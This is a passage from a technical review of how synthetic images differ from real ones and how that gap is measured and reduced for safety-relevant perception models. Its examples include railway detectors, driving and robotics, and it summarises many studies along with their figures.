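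Their own method sorts images into groups by the number and size of the objects, measures the distance between the two data sets within each group, and adds a penalty if the groups have different shares in the two sets. Its best versions reached 0.98 and 0.96, but a different version did best on each data set, and a developer would not know in advance which to use. The main benefit is that it takes less computing time. Assessing a data set takes about 13 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours to train a detector on it.

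The link is much weaker across tasks. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 similarity measures with published results for 21 synthetic data sets, from street scenes to images of the bowel. The best single measure, a learned score of visual similarity called LPIPS, had a correlation of 0.585 with performance on the target data. Without the group of data sets showing industrial metal parts, the correlation fell to 0.271. A combination of visual and geometric similarity reached a correlation of 0.834 on the data used to fit it. But when fitted to some groups of data sets and tested on others, it had a negative correlation in 19% of the splits, meaning that in those splits it tended to rank worse data higher.

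A very large distance is probably more informative than a small one. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), synthetic test sets with extremely high FID ranked face-recognition models poorly. Among the better test sets, however, some with higher FID ranked the models more accurately than one with lower FID.

### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier learns the difference between the data sets instead of using a fixed formula. The developer labels each image "real" or "synthetic", trains a classifier on part of the data, and measures its error $\varepsilon$ on equal numbers of new real and synthetic images. Let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier calls real. It makes an error on real images outside $A$ and on synthetic images inside $A$, so

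$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big[(1-P_T(A))+P_S(A)\big]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_T(A)-P_S(A)=1-2\varepsilon$$

If the classifier calls 90% of real images and 20% of synthetic ones real, its error is 15% and the distance is 0.70. Random guessing gives a distance of 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers often report twice this number and call it the proxy A-distance. The divergence term in the transfer bound of Ben-David and colleagues is a similar difference, but maximized over sets of images on which two models disagree.

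Apart from sampling error, the measured distance is a lower limit on the largest possible difference, because a better classifier might separate the images more accurately. A distance near 0 could therefore mean that the data sets are alike, or that the classifier was too small or was trained on too few examples.

The classifier's confidence can also be used to estimate the density ratio. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images and assigns a probability $c(x)$ to an image being real, the ratio is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. An image with a probability of 0.8 is about four times as likely in the real data as in the synthetic data. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the estimates become useless when the classifier is almost certain about every image.

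A large distance is hard to interpret. The classifier of Odunlami and colleagues separated synthetic from real images almost perfectly, yet networks trained on the synthetic images still ranked in much the same order on real ones. Developers can first give both data sets the same resolution, compression and colour processing, which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on irrelevant traces of image processing. The distance also cannot exceed 1, so if a classifier perfectly separates the output of each of two simulators from real images, both get the same distance, even if one is far more realistic.

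### The Thales and Faculty test

Few developers would want to base a safety argument on any one of these numbers. Thales, a defence and technology company, and Faculty, an AI company, combined several into a procedure. Thales' white paper *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025) says that developers need defensible evidence for synthetic data, and tries to provide it for one detection task. A related article, *Synthetic data is not a shortcut* (Collins, Clay and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers cannot claim assurance for a model trained on synthetic data until they can assure the data. As a supplier, Thales has a commercial interest in customers accepting such methods, although the white paper reports that the company's own synthetic data fell short.

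The task was to detect an object among clutter in images made from sound. Only 28 real images showed the object, while there were about 1,250 images each of real clutter, synthetic objects and synthetic clutter. The team made the synthetic images in a 3D program and restyled them with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that often repeats textures or loses fine detail.

The first measurements were image statistics chosen to reveal known faults in the synthetic images. The synthetic images had a much lower spectral centroid (the average spatial frequency, weighted by strength) than the real ones, so they contained less fine detail and noise. They were also more uniform on a texture measure. A developer can use these statistics to identify what to fix, but not to determine whether the differences affect a model.

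The team then trained small networks on synthetic, mixed or real data, and tested each on synthetic and real images. The mixed and real training sets included altered copies of the few real objects. The team used two scores that run from 0 to 1, PR AUC and F2. PR AUC measures how well a network ranks objects above clutter across all alarm thresholds. F2 measures performance at one chosen threshold and gives more weight to recall than to precision.

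| Training data | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Real | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Thales treats the difference between the real and synthetic scores as a measure of data quality that should be near zero. The difference in PR AUC was 0.28 with synthetic training, 0.31 with mixed training and 0.03 with real training. But the network trained on real data also had the lowest PR AUC on real images, so a developer who only minimised the difference would have chosen the worst network by that metric.

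The order reverses when the networks are compared by F2. The network trained on synthetic images ranked real objects best but had an F2 of only 0.17 on them, probably because its validation set contained no real images for choosing an alarm threshold. All the scores on real images are also very uncertain, because there were only 28 real objects to divide between training, validation and testing.

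Finally, the team plotted the internal features of the network trained on mixed data. Its training images formed four clusters, one each for real objects, real clutter, synthetic objects and synthetic clutter. The network separated objects from clutter clearly in new synthetic images but not in new real ones. Collins and colleagues see such clusters as a warning of shortcut learning. The network may have learned a separate, easier rule for synthetic images. If so, adding more synthetic images would do little to improve its performance on real ones.

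The white paper's measurements rarely give a yes-or-no answer. Thales suggests using the results as a baseline and repeating the same tests for every new version of the synthetic data, which lets developers check whether a change to the generator was an improvement.

### Activation patterns

In the same way, developers can examine the internal features of the model they intend to use. Schnitzer and colleagues propose doing this for the track detector in addition to comparing its mIoU on real and synthetic images, because the mIoU comparison depends heavily on which images are in the two test sets.

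The developer freezes the model, meaning that its weights no longer change, and runs it on both data sets. For each image, the software records the activations, which are the output values of the neurons, at chosen layers. Each data set then has a distribution of activation patterns, and the developer computes

$$\Delta\big(P_{\text{act}}^{\text{real}},\,P_{\text{act}}^{\text{synth}}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance between distributions, such as MMD. This needs neither labels nor matched images. How small the result has to be is a question for the safety case.

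Comparing neurons one at a time can miss a complete change in which neurons are active together. Suppose each of two neurons is active on half the real images and half the synthetic images. On any real image the neurons are either both active or both inactive, while on any synthetic image exactly one is active. Each neuron has the same distribution in both data sets, but no combination of their activations occurs in both.

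A large difference can also have a harmless cause. If the synthetic set contains more fog, the activations will differ even if every foggy image is perfectly realistic. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require both data sets to have similar proportions of weather conditions and objects. Comparing two sets of real recordings, for example from different days, would also help. If they differ as much as the real and synthetic sets do, the measured distance is weak evidence of a reality gap.

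The measured gap can depend on the layer. *CoSy* (2024) recorded the activation of the output neuron for each of 50 classes in several image classifiers. Activations on natural and synthetic images overlapped strongly, with slightly higher values for synthetic ones. The Thales network showed a clear split one layer before its output. The models and images differed, so the two results do not conflict, but similar outputs can come from different internal features.

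When each real image has a matching fake, developers can compare the two by subtracting activations neuron by neuron. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) does this for the 64 neurons in a network's last hidden layer. One of its tests selects neurons that reach at least 80% of their maximum on a real image and checks whether they are less active on the fake one. This selection favours a positive result, because a neuron chosen for an unusually high value on one image will tend to have a lower value on almost any other. Repeating the test with a second real photograph of the same scene in place of the fake would show how much of the drop is due to the selection.

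### Four kinds of fidelity

Matching synthetic images to real ones removes most differences in content, so the remaining differences are easier to interpret. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four ways in which a synthetic image $x_s$ can be faithful to a real image $x_r$ of the same scenario. Let $f$ be the model, $f^{l}$ its features at layer $l$, $d$ a suitable distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance.

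| Fidelity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Input | $d(x_s,x_r)\leq\varepsilon$ |
| Latent-feature | $d(f^{l}(x_s),f^{l}(x_r))\leq\varepsilon$ at every chosen layer |
| Output | $d(f(x_s),f(x_r))\leq\varepsilon$ |
| Safety-aware | Both outputs agree on everything relevant to safety |

Input fidelity guarantees output fidelity only if the model is robust around the synthetic image $x_s$, meaning that every image within a distance $r$ of $x_s$ produces nearly the same output. If the real image lies within that distance, the two outputs nearly match. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a photorealistic image can still produce a different output from its real counterpart. Similar latent features do not guarantee similar outputs either.

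Safety-aware fidelity ignores differences that could not cause harm. Suppose a real scene contains one car just ahead and another far away. If the detector finds both in the real image but only the near one in the synthetic image, the outputs differ but the synthetic image still has safety-aware fidelity. If the detector misses the near car in the real image but finds it in the synthetic one, testing on the synthetic image would not reveal a dangerous failure. A synthetic image also counts as faithful if the detector makes the same dangerous mistake on it as on the real image, because the purpose is to test the detector.

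Cheng and colleagues took 90 images from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and made three synthetic versions of each. One imitated the look of the driving simulator CARLA. A diffusion model generated the other two, one guided by the outlines of the real scene and the other by its depth. They ran three detectors on each real-synthetic pair and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one of the two images. The CARLA-style images generally gave the fewest mismatches and the depth-guided images the most.

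The team then tried to calibrate the synthetic images by changing their contrast, brightness and sharpness. They tested five values of each, for a total of 125 combinations. For the CARLA-style images, the best setting gave 105 mismatches with the SSD300 detector and the worst gave 130. Across all detectors and image types, the best setting gave 3% to 19% fewer mismatches than the worst. The best setting varied between detectors and did not always give the highest output fidelity.

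This is weak evidence that calibration helps. The published comparison is with the worst setting, not with the unadjusted images, and the team chose and scored the settings on the same 90 pairs. They left testing the settings on new scenes for later.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of safety-relevant was also crude. It excluded objects below a certain size in the image as too distant to matter. That may be acceptable for a slow car, but a train has to detect people while they are still small in the image.

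Matching is harder with images generated from text. When the team described KITTI scenes to the image generator DALL-E 3, they could not control how many cars appeared or where, so they had to compare the overall miss rate for nearby objects instead of checking each object.

### Which evidence the model used

A model can give the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. For example, a steering model might predict the same angle from the lane markings in the real image and from an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. None of the four kinds of fidelity would reliably reveal this. Latent-feature fidelity comes closest, but it compares all the features at a layer, including many that don't affect the output.

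Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure the difference in evidence with decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). For each image, the software looks for a counterfactual, a slightly altered copy that changes the model's output. Let $s(x)$ be a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value. The software sets a target $s^*$ that differs from the original output by 0.1 and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce

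$$\big(s(x')-s^*\big)^2+w\cdot\text{mean}\,|x'-x|+\lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

The first term moves the output towards the target, the second keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$, and the third discourages speckled changes. The software picks the step that altered the image least among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended change in output. The changed pixels form a map of the evidence that mattered most.

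The software makes one map for the real image and another for the synthetic one, averages each over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and computes the mean squared difference between the two grids. On a four-cell grid, for example, a real map of (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) and a synthetic map of (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0) would give a DFF of $(0.09+0.09)/4=0.045$. A lower DFF means that the model relied on more similar evidence in the two images. A second version groups the evidence by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to show which types gained or lost influence.

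The main experiment used 96 real KITTI images and their counterparts from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of some KITTI drives with the same camera path. Ten diffusion-based generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three frozen models then processed the real and generated images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines.

Output agreement correlated only weakly with DFF, whereas the correlation would be strongly negative if similar outputs implied similar evidence. The rank correlations were −0.14 for drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where closer outputs went with slightly larger differences in evidence. Visual similarity, measured with LPIPS, and the similarity of the models' internal features also correlated weakly with DFF, at no more than 0.22 in magnitude. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, the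 correlations between output agreement and DFF were all close to zero. The one exception for appearance was a simpler measure of image similarity, which had a correlation of −0.41 with DFF for the drivable-area model.

The generators often failed to reproduce the models' outputs, which limits what these correlations can show. Average output agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. One lane-line example that the paper classes as high agreement scored only 0.20. The results might differ for a simulator that produced matching outputs most of the time.

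The strongest evidence that DFF measures something real comes from a test with a planted shortcut. The team trained one copy of the steering model to read the angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output, which meant that output agreement could not distinguish them. The map for the first copy concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its DFF from the original model was 2.1 times that of the second copy. An equivalent test for the other two models failed.

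The maps also depend on the method used to make them. The team tried a simpler method based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The results from this method had a rank correlation with the original DFF of 0.87 for drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The correlation between output agreement and evidence was weak with both methods. But for two of the three models, DFF cannot reliably show which generator is better.

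### Calibration with decisive features

Calibration had looked promising a year earlier. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small network that adjusted a generator's settings on 1,701 pairs and tested it on 425 others. Testing on separate pairs addressed the main weakness of the 2024 calibration study. On the test pairs, DFF fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines, and output agreement improved. The last two reductions are small compared with the DFF values in the calibration data, where roughly one pair in ten was above 0.57 for those models.

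The 2026 study did not reproduce the benefit. Nine of its ten generators were trained to match the models' outputs, their evidence or both, and the tenth only to reproduce the target images. None of the nine had a significantly lower DFF than the tenth for any of the three models. All three generators that targeted the steering model produced visibly poor images. With 96 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Safaei and colleagues also retrained the generators' weights instead of adjusting their settings, and selected pairs more strictly, so they cannot say which change removed the earlier gain.

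The DFF study limits its claims to single-camera images, ten generators and three models, and does not present DFF as evidence of safety. It proposes using DFF to find scenes where the images look alike and the outputs agree but the model relies on different evidence, so that a person can review them. In the main experiment, 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%) met these criteria, compared with the 13.5% expected if apparent fidelity and differences in evidence were unrelated. Each map takes about a second to compute, so screening is quick. A high DFF is a reason to question a synthetic test, but a low one shows only that one model relied on similar evidence in one set of image pairs.

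## How the gap is reduced

Developers can make synthetic data more like real data, make real inputs more like synthetic data, or train a model so that the difference affects it less. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% of the 235 driving studies they mapped try to reduce the gap. They caution that removing one difference does not show that a system will behave the same way in simulation and on the road.

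### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation widens the source distribution until, ideally, real images fall inside it. For each image, the developer draws the settings of the simulated scene at random, such as its textures, lights and camera position. If $\xi$ is one combination of settings and $p(\xi)$ is the distribution it comes from, the training images have the distribution

$$P_S(x)=\int p(x\mid \xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi$$

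In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that randomisation aims to make the simulated data cover every condition that occurs in the real data, though not necessarily in the same proportions. Randomisation is therefore meant to supply conditions missing from the simulated data, which importance weighting cannot do because it only reweights existing examples.

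In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, researchers trained a network to locate small geometric blocks on a table from a single webcam image. The simulator gave every surface a random colour, gradient or check pattern, moved the camera and lights, and added up to ten other objects. The simulated scenes did not look realistic, but the network's average error on real images was about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a clear performance gap remained.

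The researchers then removed parts of the randomisation. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures, while random pixel noise made almost no difference. Leaving out the extra objects raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, even with thousands of random textures, but barely changed it when the block was alone on the table.

Randomisation covers only the factors that someone chose to vary. Varying fog, light and texture, for example, would not add a cable trough to a railway simulator that has no model of one. In over 10,000 trials on real robots, Jin and colleagues found that varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting. The 2017 experiment had kept the table height fixed.

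The randomised factors also must not affect the correct answer, an assumption that *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes explicit. An obstacle detector can be trained on boulders of any colour, but randomising the colour of a signal lamp would ruin the training data for a model that reads signals.

Tests of randomisation can be circular. In *VLK* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, randomising the light and camera during training raised the success rate for walking from 41% to 90%. But the team measured this in simulation, while varying the same factors. The result shows that the robot's controller had learned to cope with those factors, but gives little evidence of how it would handle others.

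### Better physics and rendering

A developer can also move the source distribution closer to the real one by improving the simulator. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate a simulator against the physical system before randomising its settings, so that random variations around the calibrated values can cover real conditions.

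Without that step, randomisation may vary the wrong thing. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a project in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to make four-legged robots walk successfully. They did so only after the researchers improved their model of the motors and randomised just the remaining uncertainty. Similarly, if a simulated train brakes the instant it receives a command, randomising friction will not reproduce the delay of a real brake.

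SimOpt, a method in the same review, uses real measurements to guide the calibration. It runs a controller on the real robot and in the simulator, compares the movements, and adjusts the distribution of simulator settings until the movements match. Nobody has to score how well the real robot performed the task.

Better rendering also reduces the gap in appearance. *The Power of Light* (2026) tested a detector for factory parts in 18 experiments with different lighting and backgrounds. In the simpler scenes, light travelled straight from the lamps to the part, while in the most complex ones it first bounced off walls, floors and machines, as it does in a real factory. The paper reports that indirect light and relevant backgrounds led to fewer false detections, because direct glare hides surface texture. The best results came from a camera for which both the light and the background had changed,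 so it is hard to tell how much the light contributed.

Better synthetic scenes can make a large difference, as the gain from replacing Synthia with UrbanSyn showed, although the two sets differ in content as well as realism. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic images and physics consistently helped their robots, but the benefit shrank once fidelity passed a certain level. A developer can't easily know where that level lies for another task. More accurate light or friction also doesn't address the problem of objects missing from the scene.

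### Translating images

Image translation changes the simulator's output without changing the simulator. A network learns to make synthetic images look real, and the developer keeps the original labels.

Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a miniature car on a printed road mat of 3.2 by 2.8 metres. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track, and collected 2,559 pairs of real and simulated images of the same views. They then trained a network to reproduce the real image from the simulated one, pixel by pixel, while randomly varying the colours and brightness of the simulated images.

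To test the translator, the team took a driving policy trained only on real camera images and ran it in the digital twin. The translator reduced the policy's mean distance from the ideal route from 28.0 to 13.1 cm, the lowest error of the three translation methods compared. Because the policy had learned only from real images, this improvement means that translation made the simulated images more like real ones. The test took place entirely in the digital twin, so it does not measure how well the policy drives on the real track.

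For the real track, the team translated 43,581 simulated frames and combined them with 18,467 real ones. A large network trained on the mixture completed all four routes. The same network trained only on real frames completed two, and a much smaller network trained on real frames completed three. The result is promising, but it does not show how much translation helped, because the team did not train a network on untranslated simulated frames. The real recordings contained 75 right turns and only 10 left turns, while the simulated laps covered all four routes equally and included recoveries from mistakes. The extra data may have helped mainly by filling these gaps.

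Matched pairs of real and synthetic images cannot be collected for the scenes that matter most, such as a person in front of a moving train. Some image translators therefore learn from unmatched images. *Object Detection using Domain Randomization and Generative Adversarial Refinement of Synthetic Images* (Camaro Nogues, Huie and Dasgupta, 2018) used a few hundred unlabelled real photographs of electrical parts. Its CycleGAN trains one network to make synthetic images look real and another to turn them back, and penalises both if the result differs from the original. A detector trained on both the original and the translated images scored above 0.95 in mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

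A translator trained without matched pairs of simulated and real images can alter the labelled object. It is trained to produce images that, as a group, a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Suppose half the simulated railway images show a person on the track, but only one real image in 10,000 does. The translator would have to erase nearly all the people to match the real distribution perfectly, but the labels would still mark them as present. Checking that a reverse translator can recover the original image reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the first translator can leave hidden traces of the person in the ballast that the reverse translator uses to restore them.

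Translation can also run in the opposite direction and change the target distribution. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, which leaves the trained model unchanged and passes each incoming image through a diffusion model trained on the source data. On a train, this would make every camera image look more like a simulated one before it reached the detector. If the diffusion model's training data contained no cable troughs, it might redraw one as a rail.

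### Perturbing the frequency spectrum

Synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail. *PASTA* (Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath et al., 2022) adds that variation without using real images.

The method relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The phase holds most of the information about the shapes in the image, so PASTA leaves it unchanged. It multiplies each amplitude by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation

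$$\sigma(r)=(\alpha r)^k+\beta$$

where $r$ is the frequency on a scale from 0 to 1. An inverse transform then turns the result back into an image. With the paper's settings of $\alpha=3$, $k=2$ and $\beta=0.25$, the standard deviation is 0.25 at the lowest frequency, 0.34 at a tenth of the highest and 9.25 at the highest.

One segmentation network trained on GTA5 had an mIoU of 73.45 on images from the game but only 28.95 on the real images in Cityscapes. Its Cityscapes score rose to 44.12 when it was trained with PASTA, which perturbs the high frequencies of the synthetic images more than the low ones. Perturbing low frequencies more than high ones instead reduced the average score over three real data sets to 8.90, compared with 27.42 for the network trained without any perturbation.

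PASTA helped stronger networks less. It added 15.2 points for this network, 7.0 for SegFormer and 4.2 for HRDA, which scored 53.01 without it. Stronger networks may already rely less on fine texture.

A benchmark gain also does not put an upper limit on the remaining gap. The 15-point gain shows how much one network improved on 500 images of German streets and similar images. That network could still fail completely on a snow-covered railway line, and no gain on Cityscapes would rule that out.

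### Diffusion models and world models

A generative model replaces the simulator's source distribution with one learned from recordings. It can draw on millions of real photographs, but a general-purpose model may contain little information about a specialised subject.

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) adapted the image generator FLUX.1 to 15 types of military vehicle. For each type, they captioned 8 or 24 real photographs and used them to train a small add-on to the generator. A language model then wrote new captions, from which the generator made 150 images per type. A separate detector drew the box around each vehicle. The team also rendered 150 images per type from 3D models and compared detectors trained on different combinations of these images. They scored the detectors by mean average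 precision on real images, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5.

| Training data | 8 real images per type | 24 real images per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |

A detector trained on the generated images alone did worse than one trained on the few photographs used to train the generator. Adding generated images to the photographs helped, but adding images rendered from 3D models helped more. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that the 3D models provided a better range of viewpoints, because the generator tended to draw vehicles from the front even when the caption specified another angle. Guiding the generator with outlines from the 3D models raised the score for all three sources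 combined from 79.1 to 82.7 with 8 photographs per type.

The experiment used more real data than the table suggests. The 8 photographs per type add up to 120, and the team used another 150 labelled photographs to choose the best version of each detector. A project with only 120 real images would have needed another way to choose.

Generators can also start from a simulation. *RoboRender* (2026) generates videos that keep the geometry of simulated robot scenes but add realistic surfaces, reflections and lighting. It reports that robots trained on these videos could open drawers and fridges in the real world without further training.

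A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often in response to an action, so it can generate whole drives. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar et al., 2026) describes such models as promising for producing synthetic driving video and gives the example of Cosmos-Transfer1, which lets developers control the video with several kinds of input. But world models learn motion from recordings, which contain few of the collisions and near misses that matter for safety. Realistic frames are no evidence that the motion is right. For example, a model trained on few recordings of trains braking on wet leaves may generate a convincing video in which the train stops too soon.

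### Aligning features

Other methods change the training instead of the images. Adversarial alignment is meant to make the model's internal features look the same for synthetic and real images, so that a rule learned on one also applies to the other. The idea comes from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which a smaller divergence between the domains lowers the upper limit on the model's error on real images.

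The usual design has three parts. A feature extractor $g$ turns an image into features, a predictor $h$ uses them for the task, and a domain classifier $d$ uses them to guess whether the image is synthetic or real. Training solves

$$\min_{g,\,h}\;\max_{d}\;\big[L_{\text{task}}(g,h)-\mu\,L_{\text{domain}}(g,d)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on labelled synthetic images, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain classifier's loss on both kinds, and $\mu$ sets the balance. The domain classifier learns to tell the two apart while the feature extractor learns to confuse it. This requires real images but no real labels.

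Chattopadhyay and colleagues list results for a car detector trained on images from a video game and tested on Cityscapes. Its mean average precision was 43.3 without adaptation and 70.4 after training on labelled real images. EPM, which aligns features with an emphasis on the centres of objects, reached 51.2. Random image alterations combined with PASTA reached 59.9 with no real images. The scores for EPM and for real training come from other papers, so differences in training may explain part of the differences in scores.

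Alignment is harder for detectors than for classifiers. Objects fill only a small part of most images, so matching the features of the whole image mainly matches the background. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that researchers therefore also align the features of individual objects and compare how features relate to the predicted classes and boxes.

Perfect alignment can guarantee errors when the classes have different frequencies. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model reports an obstacle equally often in both. In each domain, the share of images in which it reports an obstacle can differ from the true share by at most its error rate there. Therefore

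$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\geq\;\big|P_S(y=1)-P_T(y=1)\big|$$

where $y=1$ means that an obstacle is present. With obstacles in half of the synthetic images and one in 10,000 real ones, the two errors add up to at least 49.99%. A detector that made no mistakes on synthetic images would raise a false alarm in about half of all real ones.

Even with equal frequencies, the features can match the wrong classes. In the example adapted from Johansson and colleagues, the weather-based model has perfectly aligned features but misclassifies every real image. The domain classifier cannot reveal this error because it receives no labels.

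### Self-training

In self-training, the developer trains a model on synthetic data, runs it on unlabelled real images, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trains the model again with those predictions as labels. Repeating the process gradually moves the training inputs towards the real distribution.

In self-training, however, the model's mistakes become errors in the labels. Suppose 1,000 real images each show one person, and the detector finds 700 of the people. If the developer treats everything else in those images as background, the next round of training includes 300 people labeled "background". A confidence threshold removes doubtful detections, but it does not recover the people the detector missed. Self-training can therefore reduce covariate shift while introducing concept shift.

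Self-training works best when the first model is already right about most real images and its errors are scattered. If the model consistently misses people who are sitting down, each round of training may reinforce the error. A developer who has only unlabelled recordings cannot tell whether the model's errors are scattered or consistent.

### Adding a few real examples

A small number of labelled real images can help far more than their share of the data would suggest. Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, trained detectors to distinguish the same 15 types of military vehicle. They rendered 12,000 images with many backgrounds, distances, angles and textures, and another 12,000 with much less variety. When they combined real and rendered images, they repeated the real ones to make up half of the training data. The table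 shows mean average precision on 449 real test images for a detector called Mask R-CNN and, in the last column, for a larger one called Grounding DINO.

| Real images per type | Real only | With low-variety simulation | With full-variety simulation | Grounding DINO, with full-variety simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 19.2 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 80.2 |
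| 24 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 90.1 |

Adding two photographs of each vehicle type, 30 in all, to 12,000 simulated images raised Mask R-CNN's score from 33.8 to 55.9. Training on eight photographs of each type and no simulated images gave almost the same score, so the 12,000 simulated images helped only about as much as six more photographs of each type.

*Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (Horváth, Erdős and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar jump. Its detector for industrial parts scored 86.32 when trained only on randomised synthetic images and 97.38 in a one-shot setting, which adds a minimal amount of real data.

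Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss several explanations for such gains but consider the question open. Real images may correct shortcuts, since a rule based on a rendering artefact fails on training photographs that lack it. Another explanation draws on a study in which detectors trained on real data differed from those trained on synthetic data mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few photographs might be enough to adjust those combinations, whereas relearning edges and textures would take many more. The photographs may also supply details that the simulator got wrong, such as the exact look of a vehicle or the behaviour of the camera.

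The last explanation fits the vehicle study well. Many of the 15 types look alike, and Heslinga and colleagues suspect that their 3D models did not capture the small differences between them. But the explanations could all be true at once, and the experiment was not designed to separate them.

Mixing in real data gives probability to inputs the simulator never produces. If half the training data came from fresh samples of the real distribution, no real input would be more than twice as likely in use as in training. Repeating 30 photographs 400 times doesn't achieve this, because the 30 photographs leave out nearly everything that is rare, and there may be no real images of a person on the track at night.

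Real images also have competing uses. *Physical AI* (2026) lists three: training the system, calibrating the simulator, and validating both. Once developers have used an image for training or calibration, they cannot use it as an independent test, so improving the model may leave them with weaker evidence of how well it performs.

### Large pretrained networks

One way to reduce the gap is to start with a network already trained on a huge collection of real images, then train it on synthetic data. This accounts for much of the progress on street scenes, but in the vehicle study the benefit depended on the number of real photographs in the training set. Heslinga and colleagues chose Grounding DINO because its developers had trained it on a wide range of pictures and text. With simulated images and 24 photographs per vehicle type, it scored 90.1, compared with 76.2 for Mask R-CNN. With no photographs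 the two detectors were level, and with two per type Grounding DINO was slightly worse.

Pretraining did not replace real examples of the task. Heslinga and colleagues suggest that a network as large as Grounding DINO may need more data to adapt, or that better-worded class names might have helped. Mask R-CNN also learned from the exact outline of each vehicle, while Grounding DINO learned only from bounding boxes.

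The type of network also matters. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the architecture behind most recent vision models, cope better with distribution shift than older convolutional networks. But they also cite a comparison in which DETR, a transformer-based detector, did relatively poorly on unfamiliar data. A high score on familiar data does not guarantee that a model will do well on unfamiliar data.

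The main uncertainty is which images the network was pretrained on. Heslinga and colleagues collected their test photographs from the internet, the source of most pretraining images, so some of the photographs could have been in the pretraining data. A railway operator has a related problem, because the pretraining data probably includes many pictures of trains but few taken from a driver's cab at night, and the operator usually cannot search the data to check.

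### Variety or realism

Researchers disagree about whether developers should focus on making synthetic data more varied or more realistic. Hofmeijer and colleagues favor variety, citing several studies in which it improved transfer more than realism did. The 2017 experiment with unrealistic textures supports their view, as does the vehicle study. With the same number of simulated images, the full-variety set in the vehicle study scored 14.6 points higher than the low-variety set without real images, and 15.3 points higher with two real images per type. With 24 real images per type, adding the low-variety set did not improve the score, while adding the full-variety set raised it by 4 points. Among street-scene datasets, GTA5 also outperformed the more realistic Synscapes on the varied images of WildDash2.

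The number of images seems to matter much less than how they differ. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a study of industrial parts, the last increase in training set size, to 3,200 images, raised the score only from 94.9 to 95.1. Replacing hand-picked textures with random but physically realistic materials also narrowed the gap.

The evidence for realism includes robot trials by Jin and colleagues, in which higher fidelity consistently helped. *RoboRender* criticises ordinary randomisation for producing incoherent images that still fail to match real materials and light. In Fokkinga and colleagues' tests, generated images alone scored 48.8 and rendered ones 26.6, but this comparison is not a fair test of realism because only the generator had been trained on real photographs of the vehicles. Once the training data included those photographs, the rendered images were more useful than the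 generated ones.

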